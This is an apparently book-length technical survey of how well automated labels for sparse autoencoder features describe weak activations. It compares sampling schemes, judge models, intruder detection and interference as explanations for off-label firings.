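For a few concepts, a simple program can check whether the text fits the label, without a language model as judge. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Their program identified Arabic characters by the blocks reserved for them in Unicode, the standard system for encoding text. It scored tokens that are only part of a character by how often they occur in Arabic script.

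Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The share rises with activation strength, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

The label is therefore almost always right for strong firings and wrong for about three quarters of the weakest ones. Still, about 25% of the weakest firings are on Arabic script, which is about 190 times its share of the training data. Even the weakest firings are therefore evidence of Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues also found that most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic text.

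These percentages measure feature specificity, the share of firings on which the concept is present. If someone applied the label perfectly, the percentages would also be the label's recall at each level. The label's precision would correspond to feature sensitivity, the share of Arabic tokens on which the feature fires, which is well below 100%. The feature did not fire on five examples of the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fired instead. When an Arabic character spans several tokens, the feature typically fires only on the last one.

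The program also makes mistakes. It counts punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence, so some of the apparent errors may be correct firings. The program for a DNA feature accepted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. When Bricken and colleagues looked at a sample of passages from different activation levels, the text was DNA in all but two of the cases where the feature and the program disagreed. The program had rejected one DNA sequence because it contained a space. So at least some of the DNA feature's decline at low activations came from the test rather than from the feature or its label.

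Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a second model that differed only in its random starting point. This autoencoder produced a very similar Arabic feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. The second feature was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1, even though the label and the program were the same for both features. The accuracy of a label on weak activations can therefore depend on which dictionary the feature comes from.

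Bricken and colleagues say they picked these features because they were easy to analyse. Most features have no such program, and they give text about fantasy games as an example of a concept hard to define in code. Arabic script is also unusually clear-cut, since a character either belongs to it or doesn't. The percentages show that accuracy can fall from 98% to 25% even for a feature with an excellent label, but not what is typical.

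### Human ratings by interval

Bricken and colleagues' human ratings of 412 activation intervals cover more ordinary features. The annotator, Adam Jermyn, was one of the authors and worked blind. For each feature or neuron, he first formed a hypothesis from examples across the whole activation range and from the output tokens that the unit promoted. He then scored the sampled intervals separately on a 14-point scale:

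| What he rated | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the hypothesis | 3 |
| Fit between the activating tokens and the hypothesis | 5 |
| Fit between the promoted output tokens and the hypothesis | 3 |
| Specificity of the hypothesis | 3 |

A label could earn an extra point when some promoted tokens didn't fit it but had clearly weaker effects than those that did. Labels with a perfect score for output tokens could not receive this point, so the maximum remained 14.

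The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8. Intervals with higher activations fitted the overall hypothesis better than those with lower activations. The features were not chosen for having easy labels, so this is better evidence than the Arabic example that labels commonly fit worse at lower activations.

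However, the total score is a crude measure of the decline. Only five of the 14 points depend directly on whether the activating tokens fit the hypothesis. If the other ratings stayed at their maximum, an interval whose tokens didn't fit at all would still score 9, which is above the threshold for "quite interpretable". Anyone repeating the study should plot the rating for activating tokens separately.

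The median of 12 is also a poor measure of the typical firing, because evenly spaced intervals can give weak firings little weight. The annotator saw weak examples before settling on a hypothesis, so his hypotheses probably fit weak firings better than a label written only from top examples would.

The study's only annotator was also an author, so we can't tell how much another person would have disagreed. Researchers can pay more people, but *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 conference paper by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, reports that crowdsourced evaluations are noisy and costly and typically show people only the inputs with the highest activations. Evaluations that use only those inputs can't measure how well a label describes weak activations, even with hundreds of raters.

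### Claude as the judge

Templeton and colleagues replaced the human rater with Claude 3 Opus in their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. They drew roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. Opus saw the text with the activating part highlighted and rated how well it matched the label:

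| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the activating text |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to the activating text, or related to the text near it |
| 1 | The label is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the passage |
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |

Strong activations were all highly consistent with the labels, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker. Templeton and colleagues plotted how often each rating occurred at each activation level, but did not give percentages comparable to those for the Arabic feature.

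A graded scale works well for weak firings because it separates near misses from unrelated text. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on another San Francisco landmark, a yes/no test counts this as a failure, but Opus can give it a 1 or a 2. Grading is harder for the transit feature, which fires strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels. Some of its weak firings are on mechanical instructions that describe which through-holes to use for particular parts. The two kinds of text might share the idea of something passing through something else, or the connection might be a coincidence. A judge that has already seen the label may find a connection too easily.

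One way to check for this is to have the judge rate the same passages against labels from other features. If weak firings get an average rating of 0.8 with the feature's own label and 0.7 with a random one, the feature's label explains very little about them. Templeton and colleagues manually checked some of Opus's ratings and found them generally correct.

The sample of 1,000 activations is large enough to draw a curve for a single feature. If the activations were divided into deciles, each would contain 100, and the share with a given rating would have a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. Ten passages per decile would be too few to draw such a curve.

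The ratings cover only text on which the feature fires, so they don't measure the label's false-alarm rate. A label as broad as "places and objects" could score well on many of these passages. Templeton and colleagues report that feature sensitivity was harder to measure, partly because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias.

They also chose the four features because their meanings were straightforward, so these features are a poor guide to the rest of the dictionary. Using the same scale, they found that randomly chosen features were significantly more specific than neurons, but that comparison doesn't show how quickly a typical feature's ratings fall as its activations weaken. In the same year, Gao and colleagues wrote that a large fraction of the randomly sampled activations from their own dictionaries, especially for GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic,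 meaning that they did not clearly correspond to a single concept.

Tests on open-weight models show the same decline in larger samples of features. EleutherAI found in 2024 that labels for 350 GPT-2 features did worse on weaker deciles, particularly in dictionaries with fewer features. Paulo and colleagues tested more than 500 features in 2025. Detection and fuzzing accuracy fell towards the weakest deciles, by different amounts, whether or not the labels came from top examples.

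## Choosing the examples a label is written from

The examples shown to the labelling model partly determine how fast a label's accuracy falls at low activations. Paulo and colleagues measured this by labelling the same features in three ways. They released the experiment in 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

### Three labels for each feature

The experiment covered more than 500 features from dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B wrote one label from the top examples, one from random firings and one from a sample spread over all ten deciles. The same model then tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, spread evenly over the deciles, and 100 that did not.

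With 40 passages in the prompt, these choices give the labelling model very different evidence. In the earlier example of 10,000 firings with an exponential distribution, the 40 strongest make up 0.4% of the firings, and all have activations above 5.5, which is 60% of the maximum. If the prompt instead contains four passages from each decile, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the four from the top decile reaches half the maximum.

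Random sampling gives nearly the same mix as decile sampling, because 40 random firings include four from each decile on average. The mix varies by chance, though, and about 22% of random samples would contain two or fewer firings from the top decile. All three schemes become more alike for rare features. If a feature fires in only 200 passages, the top 40 cover the two highest deciles.

The median scores were as follows. The embedding test compares numerical representations of the label and the passage.

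| Examples shown to the labelling model | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random firings | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Every decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (labels from other features) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels written from the wider samples scored slightly higher on fuzzing and detection, and labels written from top examples scored slightly higher on embedding. In a separate comparison, going from 10 examples to 40 raised the median score from 0.73 to 0.76 on fuzzing and from 0.71 to 0.74 on detection, so the choice of examples matters about as much as quadrupling their number.

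But the medians combine two opposite effects. Labels from top examples were better at rejecting inactive passages and worse at recognising activating ones, especially in the low deciles. Accuracy on this test is the average of label recall and the share of inactive passages correctly rejected. Suppose, for illustration, that top-example labels gained 5 percentage points on the inactive passages. To end up 2 points behind overall, as they did on detection, they would have to lose 9 points of recall. If the whole loss fell in the lower five deciles, recall there would be 18 points lower. Medians don't combine as neatly as averages, but a small gap in overall accuracy can hide a much larger one on weak activations.

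Paulo and colleagues plotted accuracy by decile but didn't tabulate the values. All three kinds of label were less accurate on weak activations, and accuracy fell fastest for labels written from top examples. Showing the labelling model weak activations therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it. As they point out, a test on only the strongest passages would have missed the difference between the labels.

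The comparison probably favours the wider samples somewhat, because random inactive passages penalise broad labels very little. Paulo and colleagues warn that sampling from every decile can produce labels too broad to be meaningful, even though labels written this way had the highest median fuzzing score. Harder inactive passages might reverse the 2-point lead.

### Buffers and leftovers

Two features, from layers 8 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B, show how much the choice of examples can matter in individual cases.

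| Feature | Examples | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Top | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food and leftovers | Top | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food and leftovers | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For the buffer feature, the top-example label describes a buffer as something that separates or protects one thing from another, in settings such as chemistry or data processing. The whole-range label also covers "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" (the television show). The narrower label is accurate but leaves a lot out. If it caused no false alarms, a detection score of 0.74 would mean that it matched only 48% of the activating passages. The feature may respond largely to the letters "buff", but the strongest examples would not show this if they were all about buffers. A better labelling model wouldn't help much, because the missing cases aren't in its prompt.

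For the food feature, the label written from the top examples describes food or events involving food, often with leftovers. The label written from examples across the whole activation range describes tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and it scores barely better than the label of another feature chosen at random.

The top-example label's detection score of 0.89 shows that food was recognisable in most of the activation range, including weaker firings. Even with no false alarms, that score requires a recall of at least 78%, and the activating passages came equally from all ten deciles. In a whole-range sample of 40 passages, about 31 would therefore have fitted the food label, but the labelling model still missed the pattern.

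The failed label suggests that the feature often fires on small grammatical words in passages about food. The prompt marks those words, asks for a short description and tells the model not to list several possible interpretations. A model that concentrates on the marked words could easily end up describing grammar. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *Circuit Insights* with a feature that fires in anatomical text, often on words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the". The labelling model then has to infer the topic from the surrounding words, which they consider unreliable.

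Top examples produce a poor label when the weaker activations include something the strongest ones don't. Sampling from the whole range fails when the feature has a consistent meaning that is hard to spot without a clear example. One can't tell in advance which problem a feature will have, but testing both labels across the activation deciles would have exposed both failures.

### When one pattern dominates

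Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that the buffer problem is common. They write that if a feature is even mildly polysemantic and one pattern dominates, methods based on top examples "almost always recover only that dominant concept". They support this with case studies rather than a count over many features. In one, the passages that activated a single feature in Gemma 2 2B fell into three groups: anatomical text, expressions with dashes, and medical text with abbreviations or "at".

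They studied transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder also has a dictionary of sparse features, but it learns to imitate one processing step of the model instead of reconstructing the internal state. Their method, CircuitLens, works like this:

1. It sorts a feature's activating passages into 20 bins by activation and samples 100 of them. The weights nearly equalise the bins, so a bin with 5,000 passages supplies only about twice as many as a bin with five.
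2. For each passage, it finds the earlier features and tokens that contributed most to the firing.
3. It hides the tokens that didn't contribute, and groups passages whose firings had similar causes.
4. A language model labels each group, then merges the labels into one.

In principle, grouping the examples lets the labelling model use weak activations without having to find one pattern in a mixed set or infer which of the surrounding words matter.

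However, the published scores don't show that sampling the whole range helped. The researchers also ran the method using top examples from 2.3 billion tokens of text instead of 24 million. The table gives averages over the ten layers they tested, for the version that uses only input text.

| Measure | Whole range, 24 million tokens | Top examples, 2.3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity: text written from the label activates the feature strongly | 0.40 | 0.60 |
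| Responsiveness: the feature is more active on text that fits the label | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Purity: the feature's high activations are on text that fits the label | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Labels written from top examples scored higher on all three measures in every layer. Because the amount of text differed almost a hundredfold, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the sampling. The measures also favor these labels. Clarity, for instance, is higher for labels that produce strong activations, so a label that correctly described the weak ones would gain little.

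The benefit of grouping and hiding tokens is easier to see. On the same 2.3 billion tokens, CircuitLens had an average clarity of 0.60, compared with 0.43 for an ordinary labelling method that sampled 15 of the top 1,000 passages. But grouping can divide a feature's examples too finely. With one setting, CircuitLens split a feature for colour words into white clothes and green or black containers, and left a grey mouse as an outlier. The researchers thought a single group described this feature better.

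### Testing several hypotheses

Another approach still uses the top examples but tests possible labels before accepting them. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 read a feature's ten top examples and propose four hypotheses. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 wrote a test sentence, ran it through the model under study and checked the feature's activation. It then accepted, rejected or refined the hypothesis, or tried another sentence. The final label combined all the accepted hypotheses, so it could cover more than one meaning.

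Labels written from top examples can also be too broad. Neuronpedia labeled a feature in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". When GPT-5 tried sentences with "won't" and "don't", the feature stayed off, and the final label covered only "can't". Passages that activate a feature, whether strongly or weakly, can't show which similar passages don't activate it.

Testing sometimes reveals weak activations too. A feature in GPT-OSS-20B fires strongly on "terrestrial", and Han and colleagues found that it also fires weakly on "aquatic" when both words appear in a list of habitats. But all initial hypotheses come from the top ten passages. For the buffer feature, the system would discover "Buffy" only if one of its test sentences happened to include a similar word.

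The new labels scored better than Neuronpedia's on two tests, averaged over four layers in each of three models:

- When a language model wrote sentences from the label, the share that activated the feature rose from 30% to 59%.
- The correlation between predicted and real activations rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

The study covered only ten features per layer, 120 in all. A generated sentence counted as a success only if it activated the feature at more than half the maximum seen in the top examples. In the exponential example, 99% of real activations would fall below that threshold. The prediction test included passages with low, medium and high activations, but the researchers reported one average for all three.

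### Adding examples with low activation

If active passages can't show where a feature stops activating, one remedy is to also show the labelling model passages where the feature is weak or off. In November 2026, Gu, Beattie and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders for two image models in *From Activation to Intervention*. They called the images with the lowest activations "bottom examples".

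GPT-5.6 Terra was given the examples for a feature and two new images, and had to choose the image that activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. The two images were similar overall, to make the task harder. Adding bottom examples to top ones improved accuracy in all eight combinations of dataset and image model, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points, with 1,000 features per combination. For one model on a dataset of North American birds, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 73.0%.

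That test used the example images directly, without a text label. In a smaller test on 200 bird features, GPT-5.6 Terra first had to summarise the evidence in one sentence:

| Evidence behind the sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 62.9% |
| Top examples and edited images | 64.7% |
| Top and bottom examples | 67.3% |
| Top examples, bottom examples and edited images | 67.1% |

The edited images show a picture after the researchers raise or lower the feature's activation. They helped when the labelling model had only top examples, but added nothing once it also had bottom ones. When GPT-5.6 Terra looked at the images directly, using all the evidence gave 72.9%. Gu and colleagues suggest that a single sentence can hold only a limited amount of information. If they are right, adding more varied examples will eventually stop helping unless the label can also be longer.

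Bottom examples are useful mainly as a contrast, and they don't make the label describe weak activations. In every test pair, the more active image was above the 85th percentile for that feature, and the other image's activation was less than 15% as strong. The test therefore measured whether a label separates strong activations from weak or absent ones. A label could do this perfectly without helping to distinguish a weak activation from none.

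### How much depends on the draw

Chance affects a label's score even when the rule for choosing examples is fixed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a July 2026 study, drew ten passages at random from each feature's top 100, wrote and scored a label, and repeated this five times. It then measured the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share near 1 would mean that a feature scores about the same on every draw, while a share near 0 would mean that its score is mostly noise.

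For detection, the share was 0.18 in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 0.07 in the larger Apertus-8B. For simulation, it was slightly below zero in both models, which means effectively no reliability. The ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another only a little more than they would by chance. In Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%.

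The labels probably changed less than their scores. Labels from different draws stayed similar in meaning by two automatic measures. When the researchers only reworded a label and kept the same test passages, the share for detection was 0.82 in Pythia-160M and 0.93 in Apertus-8B. Some of the instability probably came from the test, because each detection test used only ten activating and ten inactive passages.

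Average scores were much more stable than the scores of individual features, which is reassuring for the comparison of 500 features by Paulo and colleagues. The buffer and food cases need more caution because each label was written from a single set of examples, and another random draw might have made the food pattern obvious. Their gaps of 19 and 35 points in detection are too large to be explained by the size of the test, since a score from 200 passages has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points.

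The July 2026 study used only strong activations to write and test labels. Its results show that it matters which of the top 100 passages are drawn, but not whether sampling from a wider range of activations would make labels more or less stable. Of the studies compared here, only the one by Paulo and colleagues scored weak activations separately.

| Study | Examples behind the label | Do the tests cover weak firings? |
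|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Top, random or every decile | Yes, with a score for each decile |
| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | Whole range or top, in groups | Not separately |
| Han and colleagues | Top ten, then test sentences | In one of two tests, with no separate score |
| *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* | Top ten, or ten of the top 100 | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Top and bottom images | Only as a contrast to strong activations |

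### Which examples to use

Top examples are the best choice for finding features, for example when searching a dictionary for a concept or for a feature to study further. For this use, the label has to be short and recognisable, and it matters little if it leaves out weak activations. The prompt should also include inactive passages that contain the same or similar words, to avoid mistakes like the one with "n't".

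A label written from examples across the whole range of activations is better suited to explaining why a feature fired in a particular passage, since most firings are weak. Sampling by decile is safer than sampling at random because it guarantees some fairly strong examples. I expect that adding a few of the very strongest passages would also help, by making a pattern like food easier to see, but Paulo and colleagues didn't test this.

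A label written from the top examples is the safer default for predicting where a feature will fire in new text, because that task requires precision. It should be reported with the activation level above which it has been accurate. A label written from the whole range of activations is worth using only if it also does well on inactive passages that resemble the active ones.

Studies that compare dictionaries or labelling methods should choose examples the same way, repeat the sampling several times and test labels on every activation decile. Otherwise, the effect of choosing different passages can be mistaken for a difference between dictionaries.

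For an important feature, it is best to write both a top-example label and a whole-range label and test them on the same passages. Paulo and colleagues estimate that testing a second label with detection costs about 30 times as much as writing it, but both costs are trivial for a few hundred features. If the two labels score about the same in every decile, the shorter one is usually more useful. If the top-example label scores higher in the high deciles and the whole-range label scores higher in the low ones, both are worth keeping, with a record of which activations each one describes.

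## Whether the fault lies in the label or in the feature

Paulo and colleagues found that labels are less accurate on weak activations, whichever examples the labels were written from. The weak activations may share something that the label leaves out, in which case a better label would help, or they may have nothing in common, in which case no label will fit them. Detection, fuzzing and simulation can't show which is true, because they test a feature and its label together.

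### Finding the odd one out

Intruder detection, which Paulo and Belrose described in 2025, tests a feature without using a label. They adapted it from research on topic models, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. It works like this:

1. The tester picks an activation decile at random and draws four passages from it, each 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked.
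2. The tester adds an intruder, a passage on which other features fire but this one is off. It has about as many marked tokens as the other passages, in random places, so that the marks don't give it away.
3. A person or a language model sees the five passages as a numbered list and picks the one that doesn't belong. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

A feature's score is its average accuracy over the deciles. Because the four activating passages in each test come from the same decile, the tester can also plot accuracy against activation strength.

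Paulo and Belrose ran this test on 56 features from four autoencoders for SmolLM2 135M, a small open-weight language model. They did the human part themselves, without knowing which decile each passage came from. Human accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If a person either recognises the intruder or picks at random, 65% accuracy means they recognised it about 56% of the time, and 78% accuracy means about 73%.

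Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the lowest, but it stayed well above chance even in the lowest. The most interpretable features kept an accuracy of more than 75% in their low deciles, while the others dropped more sharply. These top features were selected for their average accuracy over all deciles, so they were likely to do fairly well in the low ones. But a high average didn't guarantee this, since a feature could average 84% by scoring 100% in eight deciles and 20% in the other two. The result therefore shows that the weak activations of some features follow a pattern that an evaluator can see.

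Language models can do the judging, but the choice of model matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores, although people usually found the features somewhat easier. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was right only 27% of the time, so nearly every feature would look incoherent if it were the judge.

The same study includes a test that needs less compute, called example embedding scoring. A model with 22 million parameters turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the test measures whether activating passages are more similar to one another than to inactive ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The top decile scored between 0.64 and 0.70, but scores in the other deciles were close to 0.5. The scores correlated with human intruder accuracy at 0.48, compared with 0.84 for intruder detection by a language model. The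 small model compares whole passages and probably doesn't make use of the marks around the activating tokens. A score near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a feature's activations have nothing in common.

### Reading intruder scores beside label scores

Running both intruder detection and ordinary detection on the weak deciles can give four outcomes. "High" label recall here means recall well above the false-alarm rate.

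| Intruder accuracy | Label recall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The label describes the weak firings |
| High | Low | The weak firings share something that the label leaves out |
| Near 20% | Low | The feature has no clear pattern at this level, or the judge can't see it |
| Near 20% | High | The pattern is real but hard to spot in four passages |

The food feature from the previous section may belong in the last row. Its top-example label worked well across most of the activation range, but a labelling model given 40 passages from the whole range missed the pattern. Someone who read only four of its weak passages could easily miss it too, and would then wrongly conclude that the fault lies in the feature.

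The two kinds of score often disagree. Across the 56 SmolLM2 features, human intruder accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and only 0.50 with detection scores. Paulo and Belrose think that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can put its meaning into a short phrase. If so, a label can score poorly because it has to be short, rather than because of a fault in the feature or the labelling model.

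High intruder accuracy doesn't prove that a feature has only one meaning. Suppose a feature fires equally often on two unrelated concepts, and the judge always recognises which passages share a concept. There are three cases:

- All four activating passages are about the same concept (probability 1/8). The judge finds the intruder.
- Three are about one concept and one is about the other (1/2). Two passages now look out of place, so the judge is right half the time.
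- Two are about each concept (3/8). The intruder is the only passage without a partner, so the judge finds it.

The expected accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3}{8} = 75\%$$

With ten equally common concepts, it would fall to about 29%. Intruder detection is good at exposing features that fire on many different things, but a feature with two clear meanings can easily pass the test.

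A feature can also pass because of a superficial pattern. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used intruder detection on a model that predicts protein structures. Proteins are chains of amino acids, so the "passages" were stretches of protein with some amino acids marked. Over 5,640 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the intruder 34.3% of the time. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were marked found it 36.3% of the time. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude as the judge, 16 also passed with the rule.

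The prompt told Claude to start with the identity of the amino acids, which may have encouraged this shortcut. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acids as the activating examples when testing for context. The equivalent in text would be an intruder with the same marked word. If the four activating passages all contain "bank", an intruder without that word is easy to find, even for a judge that can't tell whether the feature is about money or rivers.

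Low accuracy can also come from the judge. In an early version of the protein test, Claude could write only 16 tokens before answering. It scored 17%, slightly below chance, on 20 features that were known to track a particular amino acid. With 512 tokens, it scored 97%. A tester should run the same set-up on a few features whose meaning is already clear before concluding that a feature's weak firings are incoherent.

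### Intruders from another decile

Standard intruder detection can miss a change in a feature's meaning between strong and weak activations, because all four activating passages come from the same decile. A feature that fired strongly on skiing and weakly on dogs could score perfectly in every decile. The variant that can detect such a change uses five passages that all activate the feature, with one from a different decile than the other four.

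Paulo and Belrose predicted the results for two simple kinds of feature. If a feature stands for one concept that is either present or absent, strong and weak passages should look alike, and accuracy should be near 20%. If the concept comes in degrees, passages should look alike in neighbouring deciles and different in distant ones, and it shouldn't matter which decile supplies the single passage. The same reasoning applies to features whose meaning changes with activation strength.

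| Kind of feature | Four strong passages, one weak | Four weak passages, one strong |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, present or absent | About 20% | About 20% |
| One concept that comes in degrees | Well above 20% | The same |
| One concept when strong, another when weak | Well above 20% | Well above 20% |
| One concept when strong, a mixture when weak | Well above 20% | About 20% or lower |
| Measured on SmolLM2 | 51% | About 13% |

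The results rule out the idea that most of these features are both binary and monosemantic. They also don't clearly support cleanly graded features, although Paulo and Belrose think that some probably exist. The averages best fit a pattern in which strong activations share a coherent concept and weak activations are a mixture, though individual features could still follow any of the other patterns.

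The mixture of passages that activate a feature weakly probably includes some of the feature's main concept. When four passages came from the top decile and one from the bottom, the judge was worse at finding the intruder than when the intruder was an inactive passage. Weakly activating passages therefore look more like strongly activating ones than inactive passages do.

### Five causes of off-label firings

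Templeton and colleagues list several reasons why a feature might fire weakly on text that doesn't fit its label, but they don't say how much each contributes.

| Cause | What the weak firings are on | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Text where the concept might be present | In neither, if the label allows for doubt |
| Related concepts | Similar things, such as other San Francisco landmarks | In a label that is too narrow |
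| Wrong label | Text that fits a different description, which also covers the strong firings | In the label |
| Slightly wrong direction | Other concepts that the feature's direction leans towards | In the autoencoder |
| Interference | Concepts whose directions overlap with the feature's concept | In how the language model stores concepts |

The first three would usually leave a pattern in the weak firings, so intruder detection might find it. A wrong direction or interference can also leave a pattern if one other concept is responsible. If many concepts each contribute a few firings, the weak deciles will look like a random mixture.

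### How overlap turns into a weak activation

Take a feature with weights $w$ and an offset of −1, so that its activation is

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x - 1)$$

Suppose the weights line up exactly with the feature's own concept. If this concept is present at strength 10, the product $w \cdot x$ is 10 and the activation is 9. Now suppose the text contains only another concept, also at strength 10, whose direction has an overlap of 0.2 with the weights. The product is 2 and the activation is 1, even though the feature's own concept is absent.

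| What the text contains | $w \cdot x$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Own concept at strength 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Own concept at strength 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One other concept at strength 10, overlap 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| One other concept at strength 10, overlap 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two other concepts at strength 10, overlap 0.08 each | 1.6 | 0.6 |

An activation of 1 could therefore mean that the right concept is weakly present or that the wrong one is strongly present. In the last row, neither concept could activate the feature alone, but together they do. Activations like these would be especially hard to label, because all they have in common is that the concepts' contributions add up to enough to activate the feature.

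Interference can account for most of a feature's firings without appearing in its top examples. If the feature's own concept occurs on one token in 10,000 and the concept with an overlap of 0.2 occurs on one in 1,000, the overlapping concept causes 10 of every 11 firings. Those 10 all have an activation of 1, so the top examples contain only the feature's own concept.

A slightly wrong direction produces almost the same numbers. Suppose the two concepts don't overlap in the language model, but the autoencoder has tilted the feature's weights about 11.5 degrees towards the other concept. The feature's own concept then gives an activation of 8.8 instead of 9, and the other concept still gives 1. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a small tilt like this could explain why their features behaved inconsistently in the lower activation intervals. Nobody could tell the two causes apart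 using only the activations.

A better autoencoder can correct a tilt, but it can remove only some of the interference. It can do this by using weights at right angles to the other concept. In the example, this would lower the response to the feature's own concept from 10 to about 9.8, if the weights keep the same length. But the weights consist of at most a few thousand numbers, and there may be millions of other concepts to avoid.

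How much damage an overlap does also depends on how the model uses the two concepts. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two features *i* and *j* as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between the directions of features $i$ and $j$, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of tokens where both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations at those tokens. Two features that overlap heavily but are never active together have an interaction of zero.

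Very different pairs of features can have the same total interaction. Suppose two pairs each have an overlap of 0.2. In the first pair, both features are active together at 1% of tokens, with an average product of 1. In the second, they are active together at only 0.01% of tokens, but with an average product of 100. Both pairs have an interaction of 0.002, but the first interacts at 100 times as many tokens, so it is more likely to be the source of a weak decile full of off-label firings. Costa and Tolooshams therefore recommend looking separately at the overlap, how often both features are active, and the average product.

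They also show that, under simplified conditions, an autoencoder's offset cancels the average amount that other active features add to a feature's input when that feature is on. Because the offset is the same at every token, it can cancel only the average. If other features add 1 on average but 2 at some token, an offset of −1 leaves an activation of 1 there even if the feature's own concept is absent.

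### Evidence from individual features

Some of the DNA feature's apparent errors came from the checking program, which rejected one sequence because of a space. Bricken and colleagues also saw the feature fire on the characters before "TCT" in "5'-TCT". Those characters are standard notation that marks the start of a DNA sequence, though they aren't DNA themselves. When they switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting the letters that follow.

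That result is good evidence that this firing isn't interference, since there is no particular reason to expect an accidental activation to improve the prediction. A label such as "DNA sequences and the notation that introduces them" would cover this firing. Other off-label firings could be tested the same way. If switching the feature off makes the model worse at predicting text related to the label, the firing is probably meaningful.

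The DNA feature sometimes stays off for the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active feature. This fits the low-confidence explanation, because a few capital letters could be something else, such as the word "CAT". Adding letters one at a time would test this directly, by showing whether the activation rises as the text becomes more clearly DNA.

It is harder to tell whether a weak activation reflects a related concept or interference. Templeton and colleagues treat the transit feature's weak firings on through-holes as a sign that it keeps some of its meaning at low activations. The feature also fires strongly on wormholes, which makes it more plausible that the idea of a passage links through-holes to transit, but the connection could still be a coincidence.

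New test sentences would help show whether the label or the feature is at fault. If the feature represents passages in general, it should also respond weakly to a thread going through a needle or water flowing through a pipe, and stay off in similar sentences where nothing goes through the needle or pipe. If it responds to the through-holes but not to the other passages, interference becomes more likely.

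Weak activations can come from interference even when the texts are clearly related to the ones that activate the feature strongly. Bricken and colleagues found that their Hebrew feature fires weakly on other languages, especially ones with their own scripts. The feature may be responding to these languages as related concepts. But the researchers also point out that languages are natural candidates for superposition, because a text is rarely in two of them at once. The model can therefore give them overlapping directions with little harm to its performance. Both explanations predict weak firing on other languages, so we can't tell from the text alone which is correct.

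Seven of the 17 protein features that passed intruder detection suggest a different problem. They activated strongly in some contexts and weakly on many other occurrences of the same amino acid. Their descriptions named both the amino acid and a context, but Jedryszek and Crook could confirm only two of the six testable contexts against biological databases. They confirmed the contexts for nine of the other ten features, which mostly did not activate on their preferred amino acid outside certain contexts.

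For some of the first seven, the simplest explanation is that the label is too specific. A label that named only the amino acid would fit the strong activations and many of the weak ones. The weak activations would then be the best clue to what the feature represents, because they show that it activates without the context.

Comparing features for the same concept in two models can rule out the label as the cause of off-label firings. Bricken and colleagues used the same label and checking program for the Arabic feature in two models, and the feature was more specific at low activations in the second. Unless the two dictionaries use different scales, the first model or its autoencoder must cause the extra off-label firings.

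The comparison can't show whether the model or the autoencoder was responsible, because both had changed. Training another autoencoder on the first model would help. If the weak activations of its Arabic feature fit the label better, the original autoencoder was probably at fault. If the Arabic features of several autoencoders all activated on the same text that the label doesn't describe, interference within the model would be more likely.

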